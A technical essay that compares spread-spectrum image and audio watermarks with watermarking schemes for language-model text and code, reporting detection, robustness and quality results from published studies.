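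Bas and Furon also estimated the key length for BOWS-2, an international contest to break an image watermark. Its detector used 30 cones at about 35 bits each, or more than 1,050 bits in total. However, the software drew everything from a 128-bit seed, so the true length was 128 bits, still too long for anyone to win by guessing. But guessing is the weakest attack, and in the 128-dimensional tests the effective length collapsed when the attacker had marked items to learn from, even though Bas and Furon tried no more than 14. A long key therefore protects an archive against people who have never seen it, but most archives are meant to be viewed.

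### When the detector loses its place

An attacker can also defeat detection without learning anything about the carrier. Correlation works only if the detector pairs each value of the suspect item with the right carrier entry. Suppose a sound recording carries a mark over 10,000 values and scores 10. If someone removes the first value, the detector pairs every later value with its neighbour's carrier entry. The entries are independent, so the products cancel and the expected score drops to about zero, although 9,999 of the marked values remain.

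Stretching has nearly the same effect. If the recording plays 0.1% slower, the marked values are half a step out of place after the first 500, and from then on the detector multiplies by the wrong entries. It collects about a twentieth of the evidence, so its score is 0.5. Few listeners would notice the change in speed. In *Possible counter-attacks against random geometric distortions* (2000), Dugelay and Petitcolas counted these distortions, which bend a picture slightly and irregularly, among the real difficulties that watermarking software still had to tackle.

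Text watermarks can have a simple version of this problem. If a watermark chose each word's key from the word's position, deleting one word near the start would give every later word the wrong key, even though those words hadn't changed. The detector would then have to recover the right key for each word before it could count anything.

*Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (Kirovski and Malvar, 2003) handles alignment in music by combining repetition with search. The embedder slightly raises or lowers the loudness of frequencies between 200 Hz and 2 kHz, following a carrier of +1s and −1s. Each entry in the carrier covers a block of neighbouring frequencies and 5 to 10 consecutive time frames. The detector reads only the centre of each block, so it still reads from the right block if the playback speed wavers a little.

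Repetition handles small fluctuations in speed or pitch, and search handles larger, steady changes. The detector tests the recording against a grid of stretched and shifted versions of the carrier, typically 105, and keeps the highest score. It repeats this search from successive starting points along the recording. Kirovski and Malvar rely on the fact that listeners tolerate a steady change of speed far better than a fluctuating one. An attacker who wants the music to stay pleasant therefore can't move far from one point on the grid within the length of a mark, which was 11 seconds in their reference version.

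Kirovski and Malvar tested 80 clips of 15 seconds, from jazz and classical music to solo instruments and speech. The alterations included MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second, echoes, speed changes of up to 4% and wavering of 0.5%. The detector made no errors. They also ran one Latin jazz clip with ten embedded marks through the 46 distortions of StirMark Audio, a public benchmark. All but one had little effect on the scores, and that one damaged the clip until it hardly resembled the original. These are strong results, but 80 clips are too few to rule out a miss rate of 3%, and the very low error rates that Kirovski and Malvar expected come from extrapolating the noise in the scores.

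### The price of searching

Every extra alignment a detector tries, like every extra key, gives an unmarked recording another chance to match. Suppose a detector runs 105,000 tests, trying 105 versions of the carrier from each of 1,000 starting points, and its operator accepts one false alarm in a million recordings. A single test would need a threshold of about 4.8. With 105,000 tests, treated as independent, the threshold rises to about 6.7, and the mark has to be about twice as long to reach it. Ten million tests would raise the threshold only to 7.3. The evidence a detector needs therefore grows slowly with the size of the search, while the computing time grows in direct proportion. Kirovski and Malvar used only 40 versions in their reference implementation, which kept the search fast enough to run in real time.

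Searching over carriers, as opposed to alignments, soon takes a lot of computation. Kirovski and Malvar considered encoding a message in the choice of each mark from a large pool. At 1 bit per second, with marks of 11 to 22 seconds, they calculated that the detector would need between about a thousand and two million tests, which would also raise the risk of error by several orders of magnitude. They chose a pool of 16 marks and encoded most of the message by flipping the signs of parts of the carrier, which the detector can read without further search.

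Repetition also helps an attacker, who can average over the repeated cells too. The detector reads 15 cells at the centre of each block, but an attacker who knows the layout can use all 45 to estimate the carrier. If the noise in the cells were independent, the attacker's estimate would be about 1.7 times less noisy than the detector's reading. Kirovski and Malvar measured a factor of only 1.18 over more than 100 clips, because neighbouring cells in music are much alike. Even so, the attacker needs only one marked recording to take advantage of the repetition.

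Kirovski and Malvar's answer is a detector that tries to reverse the attacker's subtraction of an estimated carrier. The subtraction leaves a trace by shifting the values marked +1 and −1, so the attacker has to add more noise to hide it. They estimate that defeating the new detector takes noise of more than 6 decibels, which many listeners would find intolerable. But to provide this protection with a very low false alarm rate, the mark must run through about 80 seconds of music, and they acknowledge that a detector has difficulty staying aligned with a mark that long.

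## The green-list watermark for language models

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a text watermark in January 2023 that later papers often call KGW, after its first three authors. Its embedder computes the secret pattern for each word from the few words before it, so the detector can recompute the pattern wherever a passage starts. Kirovski and Malvar's audio detector, by contrast, has to try many alignments because it doesn't know where in the carrier a recording begins. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*, call KGW the first watermarking scheme for language models.

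### Marking each choice

The embedder acts after the model has scored every token in the vocabulary and before the program draws the next one. It hashes the last h tokens, called the context window, together with a secret master key. The resulting number looks random but is always the same for the same input. It seeds a generator that shuffles the vocabulary and puts a share γ of it on a green list and the rest on a red list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, γ = 0.25 and h = 1, the green list always has 12,500 tokens, but the tokens on it after "and" are a different set from those after "the".

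In the simplest version, the model can write only green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of 16 green tokens gives z = 4, so even a very short text is detectable. But the word after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", and if that token is red, the model can't write the name.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer rule, which adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. These scores are called logits. The standard formula gives each token a weight of e raised to its logit and divides by the total weight, so adding δ multiplies a green token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. If the green tokens together had probability p before, they now have

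p′ = e^δ·p / (e^δ·p + 1 − p)

Suppose a model's probabilities for the next word after "The weather today was cold and…" are 0.4 for "overcast", 0.4 for "grey" and 0.2 for "windy". If only "grey" is green and δ = 2, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.83, while "overcast" falls to 0.11 and "windy" to 0.06. The program then draws a word as usual and moves to the next position, where a new hash gives a new green list.

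### Counting at detection

The detector splits the text into tokens, hashes each context window with the master key to recreate the green list for the next token, and checks whether that token is on the list. It skips the first h tokens because their lists depend on a prompt that the detector doesn't have. It then computes the same score as for the 36-token passage, z = (g − γT)/√(γ(1 − γ)T), where g is the number of green tokens among the T scored.

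Suppose a passage has T = 200 tokens, g = 90 of them green, and the green list holds a fraction γ = 0.25 of the vocabulary. Unmarked text would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or 6.1. The surplus is 40, so z = 40/6.1, or 6.5, well above the usual threshold of 4. A passage four times as long with the same green share would have twice the z-score. The detection score grows with length in the same way in the image watermark of Cox and colleagues.

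### The match with spread spectrum

The two detectors compute the same quantity. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the carrier is +1 for a green token and −1 for a red one. At each position, the text is represented by a list with a 1 for the token that appears and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the carrier entry by entry and adding up the products gives +1 or −1, and the sum over the whole text is the green count minus the red count. Cox and colleagues divide this sum by the square root of W*·W*, which here is √T, and the result is exactly z. For γ = 0.25, the carrier has to be +1.73 for green and −0.58 for red to keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

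| Spread-spectrum image mark | Green-list text mark |
|---|---|
| Coefficients of the picture | Next-token distributions |
| Sign of a carrier entry | Colour of a token in a given context |
| Strength α | Bias δ |
| Number of marked coefficients n | Number of scored tokens T |
| Correlation with the carrier | Surplus of green tokens |

The carrier is much larger in text. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes it as a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. With 50,000 tokens and h = 1, the table has 2.5 billion entries, compared with about 1,000 in the image watermark. A 200-token text uses at most 200 of the table's entries. *TATTOOED* (2022), which presents a watermark for neural network parameters, notes that a spread-spectrum receiver needs either the pseudorandom sequence or the method that generated it. The text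 detector uses the method to generate each row when it needs it, so the table doesn't have to be stored.

The exact size of the green list hardly matters. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fix it by shuffling the vocabulary, while Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, colour each token green independently with probability γ. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and γ = 0.5, the size then has a standard deviation of about 195 tokens. Ceppi and Sanchez prove that the number of green tokens in unmarked text has the same distribution either way, and in their tests the two methods detected marked text about equally well. Independent colouring also more closely resembles the independent carrier entries of a spread-spectrum mark.

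Spreading also works the same way. In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) prove that adding δ moves a next-token distribution by at most δ²/8 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the green tokens always start with a total probability of 0.5, 100 tokens with δ = 1 give an average z of 4.6, and 400 tokens with δ = 0.5 give 4.9. The limits on the divergence add up to 12.5 in both cases. A longer text therefore allows a smaller change at each position but leaves the total change about the same, just as it does when Cox and colleagues spread a mark over more coefficients.

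### Choices that carry almost nothing

The match begins to fail when the model is nearly certain of the next word. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) gives the rise in the green tokens' probability as

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(e^δ − 1) / (1 − p + p·e^δ)

The rise is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1, which happens whenever a single word has almost all the probability. For example, a model completing "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" might give "Mathematica" a probability of 0.99 and one rival the rest. If "Mathematica" is red, the rival is green and δ = 2, the probability of "Mathematica" falls only to 0.93. The model still almost always chooses "Mathematica", but the choice gives the detector very little evidence.

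With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, averaged over every way of colouring the candidate words, the weather sentence ends in a green word 76% of the time and the Newton sentence 51.7% of the time. A text made up of choices like the first would reach an average z of 4 after about 60 tokens, while one made up of choices like the second would need about 14,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe this dependence with a quantity they call spike entropy, which is low when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability. They use it to calculate a lower limit on the expected number of green tokens. For 200-token texts with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the limit was 142 green tokens, and they counted 159.5 on average. At a z threshold of 4, the detector missed 1.6% of the texts, all of them in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy. The failures they show include a hockey report that follows a fixed template (z =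 2.4) and a near copy of a real article about a rugby league team (z = −1.1).

Random colouring also leaves some choices unmarked even though they have room for a mark. Gu, Du and Grundy (2026), in *SSG*, point out that if two words share nearly all the probability and γ = 0.5, both get the same colour half the time. Adding δ to both or to neither then leaves the choice between them unchanged. With m such words, the chance that all have the same colour is 2^(1−m), or a quarter for the three words in the weather example.

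The problem is worst in code and mathematics. Gu and colleagues tested the green-list scheme with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 on programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the detector caught only 22% of watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 1%, and watermarking reduced the share of correct programs from 31.8% to 26.2%.

Gu and colleagues propose sorting the tokens by probability, pairing neighbours, and making one of each pair green. This raised detection from 22% to 39%, with 25.6% of programs correct. But the pairs depend on the model's ranking of the tokens, so the detector has to run the model to reproduce them. This loses the original scheme's advantage of detection without the model, and makes the detector more like an image detector that needs the original picture.

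Entropy also affects where a designer can put the mark. Cox and colleagues hide it in the strongest parts of a picture, but the words a model is most certain of can't carry much of a mark. Most of the signal comes from choices between words the model finds about equally likely, such as "overcast" and "grey", and these are probably the words an editor can most easily change without harming the text.

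### A mark in unfinished text

As a language model writes, each word that the watermark influences becomes part of the input for the next one. To prove that the score of marked text grows with length, Zhao and colleagues therefore have to assume that making green tokens likelier now doesn't make them rarer later. Spread-spectrum designers need no such assumption, because the embedder adds the carrier to each coefficient of a finished picture independently.

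Generating the text while marking it can help the embedder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues combined their scheme with beam search, in which the program develops several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable. The program can then reject an awkward green word in favour of a sequence that is both green and fluent. With eight candidates, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the average z passed 5 after only 35 tokens, and stronger marks added very little to perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a second, usually larger, model, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for poor quality.

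The watermark can also lead a model to a different argument by altering one word. Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, examined three medical questions in detail by fixing the opening words of the model's reasoning. When the opening pointed to a wrong diagnosis, an unmarked model often dismissed it, while a watermarked model was more likely to follow it. Accuracy fell by 14 to 25 percentage points. Three questions are a small sample, but the same effect could plausibly occur in any long chain of reasoning.

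Rieff and colleagues also studied four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Applying the green-list mark with δ = 5 to both the chain and the answer made the output 36% to 69% longer. The models went back over facts they had already settled, such as whether a patient's calcium was normal. When the mark covered only the final answer, the quality of the reasoning did not change. This way of limiting the harm has no close equivalent in images, but detection then depends on the answer's length alone.

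Another difference is that a token, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed slightly. Weakening the watermark only makes it less likely that one word replaces another, so a faint mark leaves most words alone and occasionally changes one completely. The texts that Rieff and colleagues marked with five different schemes contained errors such as "plutonium channels" for "potassium channels" and the bacterium "Streptococcus epidermidis" for "Staphylococcus epidermidis". Each error affects only a word or part of a word, but a doctor can't ignore it the way a viewer ignores a slightly brighter pixel.

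### What δ buys and what it costs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues first tested the watermark on OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards. They prompted it with the openings of news-like web texts, had it generate about 200 tokens, and used the larger OPT-2.7B to measure perplexity. At a threshold of 4 and γ = 0.5, the detector caught 76.7% of marked texts with δ = 1, 98.4% with δ = 2 and 99.6% with δ = 5. It raised no false alarms in runs of about 500 texts, too few to test a rate of 3 in 100,000.

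Ceppi and Sanchez repeated the measurement on Qwen3-8B with texts of up to 200 tokens. Their results for the original scheme with h = 1 and γ = 0.25 show both sides of the trade-off. Unmarked text had a perplexity of about 5.4.

| Bias δ | Average z | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 11.2 |

Going from δ = 1 to δ = 2 doubles the score and multiplies the rise in perplexity by about five. Going from 5 to 10 adds only 13% to the score but another 4.3 to perplexity. The score levels off because it can't rise further once every token is green. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the maximum z is 24.5, and choices with no green candidate keep it below that. At δ = 2, individual scores vary by about 2 around their average, so if they follow a bell curve, roughly 8% of marked texts fall below 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues missed 0.6%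 with the same settings. The difference may arise because the newer model has fewer likely tokens to choose from, although the prompts and lengths also differ.

The size of the green list also matters. With δ = 2, Ceppi and Sanchez measured an average z of 5.8 and a perplexity rise of about 1.0 at γ = 0.5, so the larger list gave a weaker mark and did less damage. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied γ from 0.3 to 1 on LLaMA-2-7B, using a related scheme that carries a 64-bit message. At γ = 1 every token is green and δ cancels out of the formula, so there is no mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got the best balance between z and perplexity with γ as small as 0.1, which suggests that a designer may do better with a short green list and a smaller δ than with a long list and a larger δ.

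However, perplexity is a poor guide to how much quality users lose. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports tests of a related watermark, also with a strength δ, on the models OLMoE and DeepSeek. Detection rose steeply up to δ = 3 and then levelled off, while perplexity kept rising. Benchmark accuracy changed by at most 0.9% up to δ = 4, but at δ = 8 it fell by 2.5% on OLMoE and 7.4% on DeepSeek. Ordinary further training of the same models raised perplexity less than any watermark with δ above 1, but it lowered accuracy more than the watermark did at δ = 3.

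A watermark can also do damage that accuracy scores don't reflect. Rieff and colleagues set each scheme to the weakest strength at which the detector caught 99% of marked answers at a 1% false positive rate, and gave the models multiple-choice medical questions. With the green-list mark, the accuracy of Phi-4-14B fell only from 81.4% to 80.7%, but the share of answers that were right despite flawed reasoning or terminology rose from 11.4% to 20.9%. For Lingshu-7B, a medical model that also reads images, invented terms rose from 1.5 to 14.7 per 100 questions with almost no change in accuracy. Accuracy did fall by 17.4 points for one model, OpenBioLLM-70B, but it was stable for Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size.

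The language model Gemini 3 Flash found these errors. In a sample checked by a physician, the two agreed well on invented terms but only moderately on misused real terms. The study also leaves out the largest commercial models, which watermarking may affect less. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, watermarking with δ = 1 and h = 1 lowered LLaMA models' average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and code from 20.5 to 19.1 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 32.6 to 32.2 for the 30-billion-parameter model.

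### One green list for every position

Zhao and colleagues simplify the scheme by setting h = 0, and call the result Unigram. The master key picks a single green list, so the embedder favours the same words at every position in every text. This is the closest text equivalent of adding the same carrier to every photograph in an archive.

A fixed list is more robust to edits because the colour of a word doesn't depend on its neighbours. An edit affects only the changed words, whereas with a longer context window it also changes the lists for the words that follow. Zhao and colleagues prove that for 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, any 20 insertions, deletions or replacements lower z by at most about 1.8. They call Unigram provably twice as robust to edits as the original scheme. In their tests on LLaMA-7B with δ = 2, both detectors caught every unedited watermarked text at a 1% false positive rate.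 After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts from one collection, Unigram's detector caught 87% and the original scheme's caught 57%.

Zhao and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts from 1 to 5. The average ratings were nearly identical, at 3.665 for marked texts and 3.660 for unmarked ones. These were general continuations, though, and the raters wouldn't necessarily have spotted an error in a technical term.

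Unigram's fixed list is harder to keep secret. Green words are overrepresented in all the model's output, so anyone who collects enough of it can compare word frequencies and work out the list. Cayre and colleagues measured the same weakness for images that share a carrier. An attacker on Unigram has only 50,000 words to classify, whereas recovering every list in the original scheme with h = 1 would require observing pairs of words, of which there are 2.5 billion. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless consider robustness more important, and suggest replacing the list from time to time. That limits what an attacker can learn, but the detector then has several lists to try.

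A fixed list also makes false alarms harder to control. If a person writes about one subject and its key terms happen to be green, every mention counts as evidence of a watermark. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on the score of unmarked text that depends on how often its words recur, but it is too loose to use on a short text. For 200 different tokens, γ = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the limit is a z of about 45, although the highest possible z is 14. They instead use a threshold of 6, which they chose from the scores of real texts.

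### Repeated contexts

Recurring words cause the same problem when h is larger, though less severely. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports the first large test of the problem, which used 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens and ten master keys, for a million tests at each window size. The detectors raised far more false alarms than the bell curve predicts. Wider windows reduced the gap because longer sequences of words repeat less often, but h would have to be much larger than 8 to close it, and a single edit would then change many green lists.

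Replacing the bell curve with the exact binomial distribution brought the rates closer to theory, but they were still too high. When the detector also scored each combination of context and token only once, the measured rates matched the predicted ones for every window size except h = 0, where they remained slightly too high. A stricter rule, which skips every token whose context has already appeared, leaves fewer tokens to count, so the detector catches less marked text.

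This correction reduces Unigram's advantage, because with h = 0 each word counts only once. In chatbot answers, the detector had about 100 tokens left to score with h = 0, and about 150 with h = 1 or h = 4. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and δ = 2, it caught 16% of undamaged marked answers with h = 0, 41% with h = 1 and 44% with h = 4.

Skipping repeats can't correct a hash function that gives related lists to different contexts. Ceppi and Sanchez tested a variant of the original scheme in which the hash also takes the candidate token as input. Its hash function draws on a table with only about a million values, and unmarked texts had an average z of −0.52 at γ = 0.25 instead of 0. Replacing the table with a hash that has a larger range brought the average to −0.27. With the weaker hash and δ = 10, the model also kept returning to the same green words, and a measure of the text's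 variety was 0.40, compared with 0.62 for the better hash and about 0.70 for unmarked text.

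## Text watermarks that deliberately spread a coded message

A provider that wants to record which model or customer produced a text needs a multi-bit watermark, which has to divide the evidence in a few hundred tokens among its bits. *SimpleMark* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer message generally needs a bigger change to the next-token distribution, which also makes the watermark easier for an adversary to notice. Several schemes from 2026 explicitly borrow the spread-spectrum approach, spreading each bit over many tokens.

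### Dividing 200 tokens among the bits

The simplest way to hide a message is to let each token carry one of its bits. *PIVOT* (2026), for example, splits the text into fixed, public blocks and assigns one message bit to each block. With 200 tokens, a 16-bit message gets 12.5 tokens per bit and a 64-bit message gets about 3.

Suppose each token agrees with its bit 75% of the time, and the detector takes a majority vote for each bit, breaking ties with a coin toss. Each bit is decoded correctly about 97% of the time in a 16-bit identifier, where it has 12 or 13 tokens, and 84% of the time in a 64-bit identifier, where it has about three. An identifier is useful only if every bit is correct, which happens in about 62% of texts with 16 bits and about one text in 50,000 with 64 bits.

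Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this collapse with the model Mistral-7B in *WEAVEMARK*. The table gives the match rate, the share of 200-token texts from which the detector recovered the whole message. BiMark, a 2025 scheme, gives each token one bit. WeaveMark spreads the bits and adds an error-correcting code.

| Message | Tokens per bit | Calculated, one bit per token | BiMark | WeaveMark |
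|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 12.5 | 62% | 77.5% | 99.0% |
| 32 bits | 6.3 | 4% | 11.1% | 89.4% |
| 48 bits | 4.2 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 64 bits | 3.1 | 0.002% | 0.0% | 25.6% |

WeaveMark postpones the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With 500 tokens instead of 200, it recovered 89.3% of 64-bit messages.

### One carrier for every bit

Each token can also carry information about every bit of the message. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) give each bit its own pseudorandom pattern, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every candidate token. The embedder favours tokens whose values agree with as many message bits as possible, and the detector takes a majority vote for each bit. This resembles the model that Cayre and colleagues used for images, which has one carrier per bit.

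*ClockMark*, from October 2026, is even closer to the original image watermark because its carriers are drawn from a normal distribution. For a message of b bits, the key assigns every pair of adjacent tokens a vector z of b such draws. The embedder writes the message as a list u, with +1/√b for each 1 and −1/√b for each 0. The score z·u measures how well a token pair agrees with the whole message.

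The embedder converts the score into the number −ln Φ(z·u), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Pairs that agree with the message get small numbers. The embedder divides each candidate's number by the model's probability for that token, and the candidate with the smallest result becomes the next token.

In the weather sentence, "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.4 after "and", and "windy" has 0.2. If their countdowns are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2, they finish after 3, 1.25 and 1 units of time, so the model writes "windy". The other two keep what is left of their countdowns, 0.8 and 0.1, and resume when "and" next appears. "Windy" starts a new countdown. These rules prevent a well-aligned pair from winning every time and, averaged over keys, leave the model's output distribution unchanged.

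To read the message, the detector lists the distinct adjacent pairs in the text, regenerates their vectors and adds them up. A positive total in position j means bit j is 1, and a negative total means 0.

This is despreading by correlation, as in the green-list detector, but each bit has its own carrier, and the jth total is the text's correlation with the carrier for bit j.

The designer of an image watermark chooses its strength, but in ClockMark the model's uncertainty determines it. In a fresh race, the winner's score behaves like the largest of 1/p normal draws, where p is its probability. The average is 0 for a certain word, 0.56 for a word with probability 0.5 and 1.03 for one with probability 0.25. If the average is μ and the text has N distinct pairs, the expected score for each bit is

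μ√(N/b)

There are again N/b tokens per bit, even though no token now belongs to any particular bit. Spreading therefore divides the same total evidence evenly among the bits, whereas random allocation can leave some bits with hardly any tokens.

### Damage and the classical formula

The formula closely predicts the effect of doubling the message length in published tests of ClockMark. The tests used 500 watermarked answers of 200 tokens each, which Qwen2.5-7B generated for questions that call for long replies. With 32-bit messages, the detector read 93.4% of the bits correctly, which corresponds to a score of 1.51. Doubling the message to 64 bits should divide the score by √2 and lower the accuracy to 85.7%. The measured accuracy was 86.0%.

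The same reasoning applies to edits. If someone deletes a random 30% of the tokens, 49% of the original pairs survive, because both tokens of a pair have to remain. The shorter text has about 70% as many pairs in total, including new ones that contribute only noise. The score should therefore fall to 0.49/√0.7, or 0.59, of its original value. Replacing 30% of the tokens also leaves 49% of the pairs, but the text stays the same length and contains more noise, so the score should fall to 0.49 of its original value.

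| Damage to 32-bit messages | Predicted bit accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% deleted | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| 30% deleted | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 50% deleted | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| 10% replaced | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| 30% replaced | 77.0% | 70.6% |
| 50% replaced | 64.7% | 61.1% |

The predictions for deletion are almost exact. Replacement does more harm than predicted, perhaps because the test replaced whole words, some of which are several tokens long. So a text mark loses strength gradually under scattered damage, as the image mark of Cox and colleagues did. But guessing would get 50% of the bits right, so little usable information remains in the last rows.

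Detecting a mark is easier than reading its message. ClockMark's detector adds up the squares of the totals, which doesn't require knowing the message. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 98.8% of undamaged answers with 32-bit messages and 97.2% of those with 64-bit messages. After 30% of the words were replaced, it detected only 14.4% of the 32-bit answers.

### Adding an error-correcting code

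At 86% accuracy, a 64-bit message contains about nine wrong bits. ClockMark has no error-correcting code to repair them, but WeaveMark, published in September 2026, includes one.

WeaveMark encodes a 16-bit message as a 32-bit codeword, using a code in which any two codewords differ in many places. The embedder then adjusts the next-token distribution in ten layers. Each layer randomly splits the vocabulary in two and shifts probability towards one half. Which half depends on one codeword bit and a pseudorandom coin flip. A token can therefore carry ten different codeword bits.

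Early layers leave a clearer signal than later ones. In a test with LLaMA-3-8B, votes from the first layer were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the tenth. The embedder shuffles the layers at each token so that no bit always gets the weaker layers.

The detector counts the votes for each bit and keeps the margins, so a bit with 100 votes to 0 counts for far more than one with 100 to 99. The detector then chooses the codeword that correlates best with the list of margins. It therefore uses correlation both to collect the votes and to decode the whole block.

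Park and colleagues added these components one at a time, using 32-bit messages and 200 tokens from LLaMA-3-8B. BiMark alone recovered 20.8% of the messages. Letting each token carry several bits raised this to 24.0%, shuffling the layers to 55.9%, and adding the code to 89.8%. BiMark with the same code but no spreading reached 80.6%, so the code accounts for most of the gain. The code also halves the number of tokens per embedded bit, which lowered bit accuracy from 96.7% to 90.5%, but the code corrects more errors than it causes.

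Longer messages are harder to recover in full, even when the number of tokens per bit stays constant. WeaveMark recovered 92.8% of 16-bit messages from 100 tokens, 89.4% of 32-bit messages from 200, and 78.7% of 64-bit messages from 400. A 64-bit message consists of four 16-bit blocks, all of which must be decoded correctly.

The following results are for 16-bit messages in 200-token texts from Mistral-7B.

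| Edit | Match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| 20% cut off | 98.4% |
| 20% inserted | 84.5% |
| 20% deleted | 73.0% |
| 20% replaced by synonyms | 40.7% |

Cutting off part of the text does little harm because the remaining passage is intact, as in a cropped picture. Scattered edits do more damage, partly because WeaveMark's key depends on the two preceding tokens. Replacing one token can therefore spoil three positions. Longer messages are much more fragile. With LLaMA-3-8B, replacing 10% of the tokens left 86.0% of 16-bit messages readable but only 32.1% of 32-bit ones.

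These match rates apply only to text already known to be watermarked. Gloaguen and colleagues criticise the common practice of assuming that a text is watermarked, because most texts given to a detector are unmarked and it will still extract a string of bits from them. WeaveMark can reserve two of its ten layers for a yes-or-no mark that reliably indicates whether there is a message, but in the LLaMA test this reduced the match rate for 32-bit messages from 89.8% to 71.2%.

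Codes also make it practical to search through every possible message. *Look It Up* (2026) assigns a long codeword to each of the 16.8 million possible 24-bit messages and compares the text's bits with every codeword. The comparisons take little compute, and in most settings the method recovered the message very reliably from only 127 tokens, about five per bit.

### Why program code has little room

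*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, July 2026) applies the same ideas to finished Python programs. Its embedder doesn't need access to the model that wrote the program. It hides bits in choices that shouldn't affect what the program does.

One channel encodes two bits in a variable name by writing it as num_val, numVal, NumVal or NUM_VAL. Eight other channels each encode one bit per use by choosing between two equivalent forms, such as "a < b" and "b > a", or "x = x + 1" and "x += 1". A keyed permutation assigns the places where these choices occur to the bits of a codeword, and the detector takes a majority vote for each bit.

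The message is a four-character model name, such as "gpt4", encoded in 24 bits. A Reed–Solomon code can protect it by treating the bits as six four-bit symbols and adding 2t check symbols. The decoder can then restore up to 2t missing symbols whose positions are known, or correct up to t wrong ones. With t = 2, the codeword takes 40 bits, which is too long for many short programs. Choi and colleagues therefore use a simpler code for their main tests, with eight check bits and 32 bits in total. It restores three missing bits more than 99% of the time, but four only about 30% of the time.

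Programs have few places to embed a bit because the rules of the language determine most of their tokens, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. A program of about 42 lines has room for only 35 bits, so most bits of a 32-bit codeword get a single vote. The table shows how often the detector recovered the name after random changes to some of these places, with 250 human-written programs in each row.

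| Average lines | Bits available | Votes per codeword bit | 10% of places changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 35 | 1.1 | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| 94 | 66 | 2.1 | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| 153 | 102 | 3.2 | 77.9% | 25.3% |
| 463 | 202 | 6.3 | 94.1% | 58.0% |

The detector recovered the name from every undamaged file, so a perfect result on clean text is weak evidence of robustness. A longer code can't make up for the lack of space either. In the 94-line programs, raising t from 2 to 8 increased recovery from 59.6% to 97.6% after eight variable renames. But when an attacker changed the order of operands everywhere, the same increase in t reduced recovery from 70.4% to 29.9%, because the longer codeword left fewer votes for each bit.

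Choi and colleagues checked that every marked file could still be parsed, which doesn't prove that the file gives the same output as the original. In Python, for instance, "a + b" and "b + a" can give different results when a and b are strings.

### Rewriting and the cost of each change

A complete rewrite defeats these schemes much more easily than scattered edits do. When Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refactor 250 watermarked programs, the detector recovered the name from none of them. It still recovered the name from 32.8% of programs rewritten by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that often left parts of the program unchanged.

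Watermarks in prose survive paraphrasing better, though not well enough to identify a customer reliably. After the paraphrasing model DIPPER rewrote 200-token news texts from Qwen2.5-7B, ClockMark's detector read 85.2% of the bits in 32-bit messages. DIPPER left 49.0% of WeaveMark's 16-bit messages intact on LLaMA-3-8B. Paraphrasing replaces words and so removes whole pieces of the signal, whereas JPEG compression changes a picture's coefficients slightly.

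One way to help a watermark survive paraphrasing is to put it in the meaning of sentences. *A Distortion-minimization Watermarking Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhai, Shang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes a method that sorts sentences by meaning into 16 clusters and gives each cluster a four-bit label. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should usually keep the label.

Each message bit is the parity of several label bits, meaning that it records whether their sum is odd or even. Many sequences of labels therefore carry the same message, and the embedder looks for the cheapest. Changing sentence i costs

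ρᵢ = 2.5 × robustness cost + 1.5 × fluency cost + 1.0 × diversity cost

The robustness penalty for changing a sentence is the sentence's distance from the centre of its cluster. The fluency penalty is lower for sentences that already fit badly with the text before them. The diversity penalty is lower where the model could have generated a wide variety of sentences, and infinite where all its alternatives fall in one cluster. An algorithm adapted from image steganography finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty, and the model rewrites those sentences until they have the required labels.

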